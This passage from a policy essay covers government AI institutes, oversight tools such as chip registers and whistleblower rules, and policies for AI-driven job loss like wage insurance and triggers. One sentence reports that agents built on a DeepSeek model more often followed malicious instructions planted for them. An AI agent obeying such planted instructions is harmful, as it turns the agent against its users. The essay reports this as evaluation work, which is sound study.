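The American center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration recently renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In September 2025 it published a useful comparison of Chinese and American models, which found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would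 encounter them.

The center has since stopped publishing such results, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. The center still works with companies on new tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October Scale AI released the first test from its partnership with the center, a set of questions for judging how much a model could help with dangerous chemistry.

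The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand access to models and fine companies that refuse. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers took effect in August, as Stan (2026) noted in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Three weeks later the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

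| | UK AI Security Institute | US center (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million a year (about $88 million) | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Enough money for fewer than 30 experts | 36 in the evaluation unit |
| Power over developers | None | None | Can demand information and access, restrict sales and impose fines |
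| Work so far | Tests of leading models for hacking, weapons and weak safeguards | Tests of American and Chinese models, with no recent publications | First requests for information in August 2026 |

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 tested how quickly governments could act. The British institute, the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, published its findings six days later. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend power grids and hospitals against hackers, still had no access weeks after the release, according to the Washington think tank IFP. The agency had also lost nearly 1,000 staff since January 2025, and the administration proposed cutting its budget by another $707 million, as MeriTalk reported.

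### Does Britain spend ten times as much?

Bullock, the proponent of radical optionality, credits the British institute's early success partly to its funding, which Bullock puts at ten times that of the American center. The institute's £66 million is about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound, or 8.8 times the $10 million that Congress allocated to the center. IFP also counts part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which raises the center's 2026 budget to about $15 million and lowers the ratio to 5.9.

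A ratio of ten is also defensible. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the British government set aside £240 million for the institute in its 2025 spending plans, or about $107 million a year if spread over three years. Bullock's figure is at the high end but not misleading.

The gap could widen or narrow. In October Britain announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Trump administration has asked Congress for $27 million for the American center in the 2027 fiscal year, close to the $26 million that IFP thinks would pay for a bare minimum of tests and standards. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January that the center could "benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026).

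The center could get more money without new spending. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), House members asking for more funding pointed out that NIST as a whole received $1.85 billion, of which the center's share is about half of 1%. IFP says NIST's leaders have wide discretion over much of the agency's research budget and could move some of it to the center.

### Hiring people who could earn far more

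Staff below senior leadership at the British institute can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000. IFP's budget for the American center assumes a typical technical salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. Some AI companies offer millions. Both governments fall far short of that by about the same amount, so pay cannot explain why the British institute is so much stronger.

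Some of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay to do what they call a "tour of duty". Early access to models and support from the prime minister's office probably helped persuade them. The American center's two recent changes of director are likely to put off such people. Marsh adds that experts used to working independently will avoid jobs where they must share the administration's exact views on AI or answer to managers who know little about it.

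IFP estimates that each expert costs $350,000 a year, including overheads, so $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing. Higher salaries would mean fewer staff unless the budget also grew. NIST can already pay some senior scientists more than the usual maximum.

Secondments are cheaper. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a university or nonprofit can lend an employee to a federal agency for up to four years and keep paying some or all of their salary. The agency gets an expert quickly but loses them just as they have learned how government works. Companies cannot lend staff this way, which avoids a conflict of interest but excludes many of the people who built the latest models.

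Marsh also suggests a reserve corps, whose members would keep their ordinary jobs and join the government in an emergency. The Defense Production Act already provides for such a reserve of executives. The corps would cost little when there was no emergency. But many of its best members would work for the companies at the center of the emergency, which would need them too. The government would have to vet members in advance and decide which cases each could work on. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, but few reservists would do the same for a job they might never be called to do.

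The proposed EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could pay for fellowships and joint projects at NIST. This could bring in talent faster than congressional funding usually does. But if AI developers were the main donors, NIST's AI center would be taking money from the companies whose models it tests. Temporary staff and donations work best as additions to a permanent, publicly funded staff.

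### Whistleblowers and demands for data

Employees often know about a problem long before a regulator does, but ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report lawbreaking. Much of what worries AI researchers is legal, such as releasing a model after rushed tests. Contracts can also keep people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists revealed it.

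California's SB 53 fills part of this gap. An employee can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, even if the company has broken no law, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. But most of these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. A contractor or an engineer in another department who discovers the same danger has weaker protection.

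The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has a confidential channel for tips. Britain has no equivalent written for AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak whistleblower protection among ten gaps in the country's safeguards.

Regulators can make better use of a power to demand documents when they know what to ask for. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request or gives a false, incomplete or misleading answer. With a tip about a particular test, the AI Office's small team could work out which records to request, then use them to check whether the tip was true.

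The Commons committee also wants a legal right of access to models, because voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or that anything will be done when the institute and a company disagree about safety. It acknowledges that most leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country, but a company might then launch there late or not at all. The power would be most useful if a company stopped cooperating, while voluntary testing continued for the rest.

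### Registers of AI chips

Training a frontier model takes a vast number of specialized chips, so a government that knows who owns them also knows who could be training one. Marsh's proposed chip register would rely on this. The US government could probably use existing law to make companies in the country report their chips. Abroad, intelligence agencies could look for data centers, which are large and give off a lot of heat.

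Large AI data centers are much easier to detect than small ones. An AI chip uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A site with 100,000 chips draws about 150 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a satellite or a utility. A site with 1,000 chips draws 1.5 megawatts, about as much as a hospital. Someone could spread a large stock of chips over 100 such sites, but they would have trouble training one model on them because the chips must constantly exchange data.

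A chip register would help officials locate the biggest developers but would be little help in finding smaller users, including criminals running a model they have downloaded. It would become less accurate as owners resold or smuggled chips, so officials would need to make spot checks. It also would not show how anyone was using the chips.

### Definitions that expire

Computing thresholds in law are simple to apply, but the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it halves about every eight months for language models. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A developer could then build an equally capable model without triggering the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws.

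The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new act of the European Parliament, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. In California, a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. The European arrangement is faster, but it gives officials more power over who has to comply, so companies need a way to challenge a designation.

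In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. If Congress wants a regulator to update the definition of "frontier model", it should say so explicitly in the statute. Otherwise a court may decide what the term means, perhaps years after the technology has changed.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

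For 90 years, Congress could protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal over policy disagreements. The president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces rules against unfair business practices and much of American privacy law, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump fired one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025 without giving any of these reasons. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court sided with him, so the president can now fire commissioners without cause.

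A reader responding to Bullock's article argued that the ruling makes it very difficult to build the expert staff that radical optionality needs. That may be too pessimistic, since the case concerned commissioners, not the lawyers and engineers who work for them. But a commissioner the president can fire has less reason to open a case against a company the president favors. The same reasoning probably applies to other commissions, including the one that regulates the power grid.

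For AI, this means Congress can no longer expect fixed terms and a balance of parties to keep a new regulator independent. The three main bills on frontier models would put their regulators in the Commerce Department anyway, under a secretary the president can dismiss. Independence would have to come from other rules, such as a duty to publish test results by a deadline or a right for outsiders to challenge decisions in court. State attorneys general are also outside the president's control, which is another argument against letting federal law override state law completely.

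No law yet establishes the American center, so an administration can rename, move or close it. In June a House committee approved a bill to establish it in statute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By October the White House was planning to bring in three of the center's senior officials, citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). This might bring the center more attention and money, but critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. That is hard to rule out because the center has stopped publishing.

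### Planning for more than one future

The UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030 at the time of Sunak's 2023 summit. In the first, highly capable AI agents act unpredictably on the internet. In the second, AI takes many jobs, and in the third, criminals misuse many cheap AI systems. In the fourth, a system that looks like AGI arrives and people worry about whether they can control it. In the fifth, AI disappoints. Officials can use these scenarios, which are not forecasts, to check whether a policy makes sense in several futures or only in the one they expect. For instance, a bigger testing institute would be valuable in the first four but have less to do in the fifth. But no department had to change its plans as a result, which limits what the exercise can achieve.

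Negele and colleagues propose a step with more political weight, in which the president of the European Commission would order an official AGI Preparedness Report. Its author would have both technical credibility and the highest political standing, and would get a small expert team and ideally six months. The report would cover how Europe could benefit from AGI without losing its independence, how its institutions could cope with rapid change, and how it could help keep the world stable. National leaders would then discuss the report at a dedicated event.

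One proposed model for a report on AGI is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. It got leaders' attention, but a year later the European Policy Innovation Council, a think tank, found that the EU had fully carried out only about 11% of its recommendations. Governments would probably act on more of an AGI report's recommendations if each one named the institution responsible and a deadline.

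The joint committee of Congress that Marsh proposes would have stronger tools. The existing science and commerce committees are large and overworked, and AI involves the responsibilities of nearly all the others. A small joint committee could hire its own experts, hold closed hearings on classified information and subpoena company records. Its members would also stay in office longer than many executive branch officials. The committee could find out which AI systems companies are using internally before they release them, which Congress now learns mostly from the companies or the press.

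One precedent is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw American nuclear policy from 1946 to 1977. It had expertise and could send bills to both chambers. Critics came to see it as a promoter of the industry it was supposed to oversee, and Congress abolished it. Marsh's two-year limit would reduce that risk, although two years is a short time to win a court fight over a subpoena.

### Governments as users of AI

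Officials also learn about AI by using it, and their mistakes affect people who cannot switch to another provider. The main rules for US agencies date from April 2025, when the White House budget office told them to adopt AI faster but to take extra care with "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about benefits or medical treatment. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. The agency must then monitor the results, train the staff who oversee the system, and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to meet these requirements or stop using the system.

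Each agency's chief AI officer, who is also responsible for promoting AI, can waive these requirements. Agencies must report waivers to the budget office and publish a summary, so outsiders can at least see how often they make exceptions.

One of the best-documented successes comes from Sweden's public breast cancer screening. Researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI sorted the scans by risk and usually left the low-risk ones to a single radiologist. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. False alarms were about equally common. Later results showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings, which would have suggested that the AI was missing dangerous cases.

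In early 2025 an engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, used a language model to pick out contracts the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica reported in June that the software gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, often too little to show what it was for. The model valued roughly 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands. The department said its staff reviewed the recommendations before canceling anything. But nobody had first compared the model's judgments with those of experts, as the Swedish researchers did.

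Governments also risk becoming dependent on a few suppliers. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for a year. Such offers let agencies experiment cheaply, but agencies may redesign their work around a product before they learn what it will cost once the offer ends. In February 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, but allowed the military and others six months to replace them.

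Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that the country "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". In the same announcement, the government described a new government biosecurity laboratory that will receive up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute tests both companies' models. The credits may be good value, but a government that relies on a company's gifts may hesitate to restrict that company's products.

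Federal purchasing rules direct agencies to avoid getting locked in to one supplier, for example by making sure they can move their data to another. An agency can go further by keeping its own test cases, so that it can quickly check whether a rival model can do the same work. If a supplier withdrew, a downloadable model on government computers could keep essential services running, even if that model performed somewhat worse.

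### Cooperation between countries

Ten countries besides Britain have set up similar institutes, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed a network so that their testers could compare methods. They have since run joint tests, including one of AI agents in several languages. Common methods could spare developers from repeating the same test for each country and let small countries rely on results from larger ones. The network has no authority over companies. China, which also has a testing body, was not a founding member.

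Finland and Norway are leading a push for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed up and the EU supports it, but the Trump administration opposes international regulation, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The Commons committee hopes that Britain can use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to secure a global convention. Either the body or the convention could begin without the United States, but it would need US help to oversee most of the leading developers.

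Marsh is more interested in a narrow agreement between the United States and China. As a first step, each country would report its progress to the other and allow checks on its large data centers, with no limits on what either could build. The agreement could fail if one side suspected the other of hiding chips or using declared chips for forbidden training. A register helps with the first suspicion, but the second is harder to resolve because a chip looks the same from the outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need equipment that could detect the difference without exposing the company's secrets, and someone has to develop and test it before negotiators can rely on it.

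Delay makes all of this harder because the world has more chips every year and China makes more of its own. Preparing to verify an agreement costs little compared with the chips themselves and does not commit either country to signing one. Some American officials may still resist it because they fear inspections would help China catch up.

### Could a more capable government abuse its power?

Marsh concedes that bringing more AI experts into the executive branch could help a president take control of the AI industry. He considers this a minor drawback because he thinks the United States is fairly resistant to coups, and he worries more about company leaders acting in secret. Readers with less faith in American institutions will think he dismisses the risk too quickly. For example, a president could use a chip register meant for inspectors to find data centers to seize.

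Keeping agencies weak is a poor defense against presidential control. The American center has little money, few staff and no power over companies, yet the White House could still take charge of its senior officials within months. A larger institute legally required to publish its findings would be harder to silence. Congress could keep the powers to seize, block or punish separate from the testers, and have those powers expire unless it votes to renew them. It could also give its own committee access to the chip register, so that the president would not be the only one who knew its contents.

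## What can be put in place for jobs and incomes before displacement is clear?

Officials can test a model's hacking skills before its release, but they have no such test for its effect on jobs, which they must infer from economic statistics. In late 2026 these show a weak US job market, but not how much of the weakness comes from AI. Some support for workers would be useful whatever the cause. Support that depends on proving AI took a particular job will be much harder to deliver, because even economists with millions of payroll records cannot yet prove this.

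### What the figures show

US unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026), but hiring had stalled. Forecasters had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month, and the government also lowered its September and October figures by a combined 78,000, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

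Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers typically lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people a month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. But it could also be too high, because executives may prefer to blame AI for cuts that weak sales made necessary. And some companies cut staff to pay for AI that does not do the work of the people who left.

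Such figures are unstable. In a separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable over the summer, so the drop probably reflects the timing of a few large announcements and the reasons companies chose to give.

Goldman also estimated that construction employment linked to data centers was 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. Subtracting the layoffs from this number would not give AI's net effect on employment, because the two figures measure different things and construction jobs end when the building is finished.

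Workers are also getting a smaller share of US income. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year they fall below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times's *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). Automation could cause this, but so could a surge in chipmakers' profits, which lowers labor's share even if nobody loses a job.

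### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known attempt to find AI's effect on employment compares occupations by their exposure, meaning how much of their work a language model could do. It uses records from ADP, a large payroll company. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, summarizes the latest results. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, compared with 15% a year earlier.

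The 19% gap compares exposed occupations with less exposed ones, so it is not the share of jobs lost. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 5%, a 19% gap would mean a fall of about 15% in the exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The change seems to come mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising where people use AI more as an aid.

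The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology companies or account for higher interest rates, two of the most popular rival explanations. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The researchers say these patterns do not establish how much of the gap AI caused.

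Fairlie and Wu (2026) found less cause for alarm in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They used the government's monthly household survey to examine graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026, when a new class was entering the job market. Unemployment among these graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Official figures count people as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the past four weeks, so Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not searching. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

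Both results can be right, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café widens the Stanford gap but isn't unemployed. The household survey also reaches few recent graduates in any month, so it could miss a modest increase in their unemployment. Together, the studies suggest that AI may be closing off some good first jobs without yet leaving many more graduates out of work.

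### Counting what AI does to jobs

Better employment data is a cheap first step. The household survey is too small to track groups as narrow as young accountants in one state, and the government publishes detailed occupation figures only once a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) fills some of the gap with a dashboard based on data from ADP, a private company, but the data covers only ADP's customers and depends on ADP's willingness to share it.

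States already collect each covered worker's pay from employers every quarter to run unemployment insurance, but most do not ask for the worker's occupation. Adding occupation to these records, as Alaska did long ago, would let statisticians track employment in occupations exposed to AI without asking anyone to guess which changes AI had caused.

Laws on layoff notices either require employers to judge whether automation was a cause or don't require a reason. The federal WARN Act of 1988 generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but they don't have to say whether automation was involved. In March 2025, New York State added a checkbox for automation to its own notice form. By early 2026, about 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box, since admitting that software replaced people brings a company bad publicity and no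 benefit.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. They would also have to report positions they left unfilled because of it, which matters if AI affects employment mainly through hiring. But employers would still decide what counted as "because of AI". In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes that AI developers and other companies report things that are easier to observe, such as how heavily they use AI. Outsiders could then combine these reports with data on employment by occupation to look for AI's effect on jobs themselves.

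### Wage insurance

Many people who lose a long-held job eventually find another that pays less. Wage insurance makes up part of the difference for a limited time. Suppose a worker earning $60,000 loses her job and takes another at $44,000. If the government pays half of the $16,000 loss, she gets $8,000 a year. The federal program that ran until 2022 also paid half the loss, but no more than $10,000 in total over two years.

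| | New salary | Income with half the loss covered | Income under the old federal cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $44,000 | $52,000 | $52,000 |
| Second year | $44,000 | $52,000 | $46,000 |
| Third year | $44,000 | $44,000 | $44,000 |

The subsidy makes a lower-paid job more attractive, so she may stop holding out for her old salary and return to work sooner. One fear is that she will settle for a worse job than she could have found. The old program's rules could have encouraged this, because they excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000. With the subsidy, a $50,000 job would have brought her $55,000 a year, more than a $52,000 job that didn't qualify.

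Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) tested the program in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, the first study to estimate the causal effects of wage insurance in the United States. The program was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. All of these workers could get retraining and extended unemployment benefits, but only those aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead. Workers laid off at 49 and 51 are otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference in their later employment probably comes from wage insurance.

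Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To correct for this, Hyman and colleagues measured the same jump at 50 among laid-off workers whom the government had denied trade assistance, and subtracted it. They followed 76,500 workers in all, from roughly 1,000 employers, using tax and employment records from 2007 to 2014.

In the first two years after a layoff, workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job than similar ineligible workers. This advantage disappeared after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more, or about 26%, not counting the subsidy. Nearly all of the gain came from returning to work about three months sooner. Their new jobs were no worse on any measure the researchers had, and new salaries did not cluster just below the $50,000 limit. Wage insurance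 did not lead more people to change industries, which some supporters had hoped it would.

The program more than paid for itself, because the government saved on unemployment benefits and collected more tax. Based on the study's averages, if the worker in the example starts her $44,000 job three months early, the government saves about $5,000 in benefits and collects roughly $3,000 in taxes on her extra earnings. The average recipient claimed $5,600 in wage insurance, well below that $8,000 gain. But without the cap, the worker in the example would receive $16,000, so a more generous program might not break even. Ordinary unemployment benefits also usually run out after 26 weeks, so the government would save less by getting people back to work after that.

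The cost depends mainly on how many people qualify, how much pay they lose and how long the payments last. Brookings (2005) published a proposal for a broad American program that would have cost about $3.5 billion a year, or roughly $6 billion in today's money. Covering a million people in the example worker's position would cost $8 billion a year before any savings.

A larger program might also have different results. Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for this one, so employers had no reason to adjust their pay offers. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary by the same three economists, warns that employers might offer less if they knew many applicants would get a subsidy. If AI reduced the number of vacancies, workers who searched harder might take jobs that others would have filled.

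Trials in Canada and Germany had weaker results, though few people took part. Canada required participants to find full-time work within 26 weeks, and Germany made them apply before starting the new job. More than 40% of the eligible Americans who returned to work took longer than 26 weeks, so a deadline like Canada's would have excluded many of them.

Wage insurance is well suited to older workers with a lot to lose. Goldman's research on people who lose their jobs to technology found that those aged 35 and over are hurt most, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026). Wage insurance does not help graduates who never got a first job, because they have no earlier salary to insure, and the Stanford results suggest that this group is being affected first.

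### Paying employers to keep or train people

A retention credit cuts a company's taxes if it keeps workers it might otherwise have laid off. Anthropic suggests credits lasting several years for companies that move people into substantially different roles when they adopt AI. The main cost is paying for jobs that were never at risk. If a company with 1,000 employees was going to cut 50, a $5,000 credit for every employee would cost $5 million, or $100,000 for each job saved. Limiting the credit to people who change roles would cost less, but companies could qualify by giving existing jobs new titles.

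European programs that subsidize shorter hours have preserved jobs in recessions, when employers expect demand to return, but they have also propped up unproductive companies. The case for them is weaker if AI has permanently removed the need for the work. The US pandemic version, the Employee Retention Credit, attracted so many dubious claims that the tax agency stopped processing new ones in September 2023. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would accept some waste because he thinks AI's productivity gains will probably offset it. Nobody has shown that those gains will be large enough or that the government will collect them.

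Politicians favor retraining more than its record justifies. It costs tuition and the pay people give up while they study. A large randomized trial of federal job programs in the 2010s found that career counseling and help with job searches raised earnings modestly, but that also offering money for training produced no measurable further gain within 30 months. An earlier study by Hyman found better results for trade assistance. Workers who qualified for its retraining and benefits earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years than similar workers who did not, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period.

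Retraining works less well for older workers. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) found that its measure of successful retraining in the main federal training program fell from 0.75 among teenagers to 0.50 by age 60, mostly because older workers had trouble matching their previous pay.

The retraining programs with the best results train people for specific jobs with employers who are already hiring. In randomized trials, several of these raised earnings by more than 10%. But they usually screen applicants and depend on employers with vacancies, so they cannot easily absorb a million displaced office workers. Hyman and colleagues point out that retraining also requires predicting which sectors will grow. A two-year course is risky if AI may be able to do the new job before the student finishes.

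### Longer benefits and automatic triggers

Unemployment insurance already pays people who lose their jobs for almost any economic reason, so nobody has to prove that AI was responsible. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, and families cut their spending sharply when benefits run out. The cost of extending benefits depends on how many people are out of work, for how long, and how much they receive. Anthropic's framework cites research on the Great Recession and the pandemic that found longer benefits did little to reduce job searching, despite economists' concern that they would.

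Low caps on unemployment benefits are a bigger problem for well-paid office workers. Florida paid at most $275 a week in 2025, which would replace 24% of a $60,000 salary. Brookings lists more generous benefits for white-collar workers among the ideas now being discussed.

An automatic trigger starts support when an indicator reaches a set level and stops it when the indicator recovers, so workers do not have to wait for Congress to act. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption from AI "exceeds defined thresholds". The choice of indicator matters because AI could reduce employment in ways that the usual indicators miss.

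| Trigger | When support would start | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Benefits, the existing federal program | People drawing benefits reach 5% of insured workers and 120% of the average for the same period in the previous two years | Graduates, people whose benefits have run out and slow increases |
| Sahm rule, which economists use to detect recessions | Average unemployment over three months rises half a point above its low of the previous year | Slow increases and people who stop looking |
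| Layoffs that companies attribute to AI | Reported layoffs pass a set number | Hiring freezes and cuts that companies explain differently |
| Share of each age group with a job | The share falls a set amount below a fixed starting year | People who keep working for less pay |

Extended Benefits works best when unemployment rises quickly. If the share of workers drawing benefits rose by 10% a year, it would more than double in eight years without meeting the 120% test, although some states have adopted alternative triggers that would respond to part of this increase. The Sahm rule can also miss a slow rise, because unemployment could increase by 0.4 points every year without triggering it.

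The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have given up looking for work. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) used a 2024 survey to study displaced workers who had either found a job or stopped looking. It estimated that 18% of those aged 55 to 67 had left the labor force, compared with 4% of those under 35. If AI pushed many older workers into early retirement, the unemployment rate might barely change.

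Suppose AI keeps 760,000 young people out of the occupations they trained for. If half find other work and a quarter of the rest stop looking, the remaining 285,000 would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the national unemployment rate.

The share of each age group with a job would be a better trigger because it reflects both people who never got hired and people who gave up looking. Comparing it with a fixed year would catch a slow decline. Lawmakers would need to leave out students and set the threshold low enough to act early, which would bring some false alarms, such as the Sahm rule's 2024 signal of a recession that did not come. A false alarm costs little if the extra benefits end automatically. A trigger based on AI layoffs would be much worse, since support tied to Challenger's count could have started in May and stopped in October.

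Triggers for particular industries also make it necessary to determine what caused a layoff. OpenAI has proposed temporary help for workers hit by "industry-specific displacement". Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* compares this proposal to the restrictive rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance. Under those rules, federal investigators had to decide whether imports or something else, such as automation, had caused each layoff. It would be even harder to determine whether a layoff was caused by AI or by an ordinary business decision.

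### Capital accounts, wealth funds and taxes

If AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, temporary benefits will not be enough. One response is to give everyone a share of the profits. A 2025 law already provides $1,000 investment accounts for American children born from 2025 through 2028. Anthropic wants to extend such accounts to young adults and to workers in occupations exposed to AI, let people use the money for retraining or moving, and allow AI companies to contribute shares.

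The cost is the initial deposit multiplied by the number of people who receive it. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, a $1,000 deposit grows to only about $2,400 in 18 years. Anthropic concedes that the accounts would not cushion job losses that happen soon.

A public wealth fund invests on behalf of the whole population and can pay a yearly dividend. Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers* reports that AI companies would provide the first money for OpenAI's version. Paying 270 million American adults $1,000 each would cost $270 billion a year. To cover that by paying out 4% of its value each year, a fund would need $6.75 trillion, about three times the size of Norway's, the largest in the world. Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, often between $1,000 and $2,000. Economists have found no drop in overall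 employment there, though more people work part-time. This is reassuring about small dividends but is weak evidence about the effects of payments large enough to live on.

Governments would also need new revenue, since they tax wages more heavily than profits and would collect less if income shifted from workers to owners. Proposals include higher taxes on capital gains and a tax on tokens, the units of text in which companies measure AI use. A token tax would be easy to calculate but would apply equally to a hospital using AI to find cancers and a company using it to replace its call center. Large companies could avoid some of the tax by running downloadable models on their own computers.

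A more modest reform would stop the tax system from favoring machines. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labor at more than 25% but software and equipment at about 5%. Congress has since increased the tax breaks for new equipment. Narrowing this gap would make sense whether or not AI causes mass unemployment, because companies would have less reason to automate work that people do just as well.

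### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". They range from the wealth fund to health care and pensions that follow workers between jobs. Anthropic's framework is more specific and ties its measures to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, it would introduce wage insurance, retention credits, training grants and wider capital accounts. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits and support government rules that slow displacement, provided they applied to every company. For unemployment above historical peaks, it lists a universal basic income and new taxes as options but does not yet recommend any of them.

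Anthropic's main trigger, 10% unemployment, has the weaknesses of any unemployment rate and would come very late. The United States has reached that level only briefly since the 1930s. The framework also advises governments to watch wages, workforce participation and labor's share of income, but sets no thresholds for them.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell the technology that may displace people, and some of their proposals would help their business. A tax credit for employers that retain staff while adopting AI would make adoption cheaper. Citizens whose accounts held shares in AI companies would lose money if strict regulation reduced profits. Tech Policy Press notes that OpenAI's paper moves from the needs of poor communities to a request for faster expansion of energy infrastructure, and calls the wealth fund's mechanisms vague. Anthropic has pledged $200 million for research on promising policies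 but gave few details at first (Fortune, 2026). The companies' financial interest is a good reason to have independent economists run the trials, but not to reject wage insurance, which economists were proposing in the 1980s.

Independent economists are much less sure than the companies that large changes are coming. Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years, though that was before AI agents were widely used. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh have modeled a future in which output grows rapidly and wages collapse once machines can do almost everything. Policies suited to one of these futures could be wasteful or inadequate in the other.

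### The case for waiting

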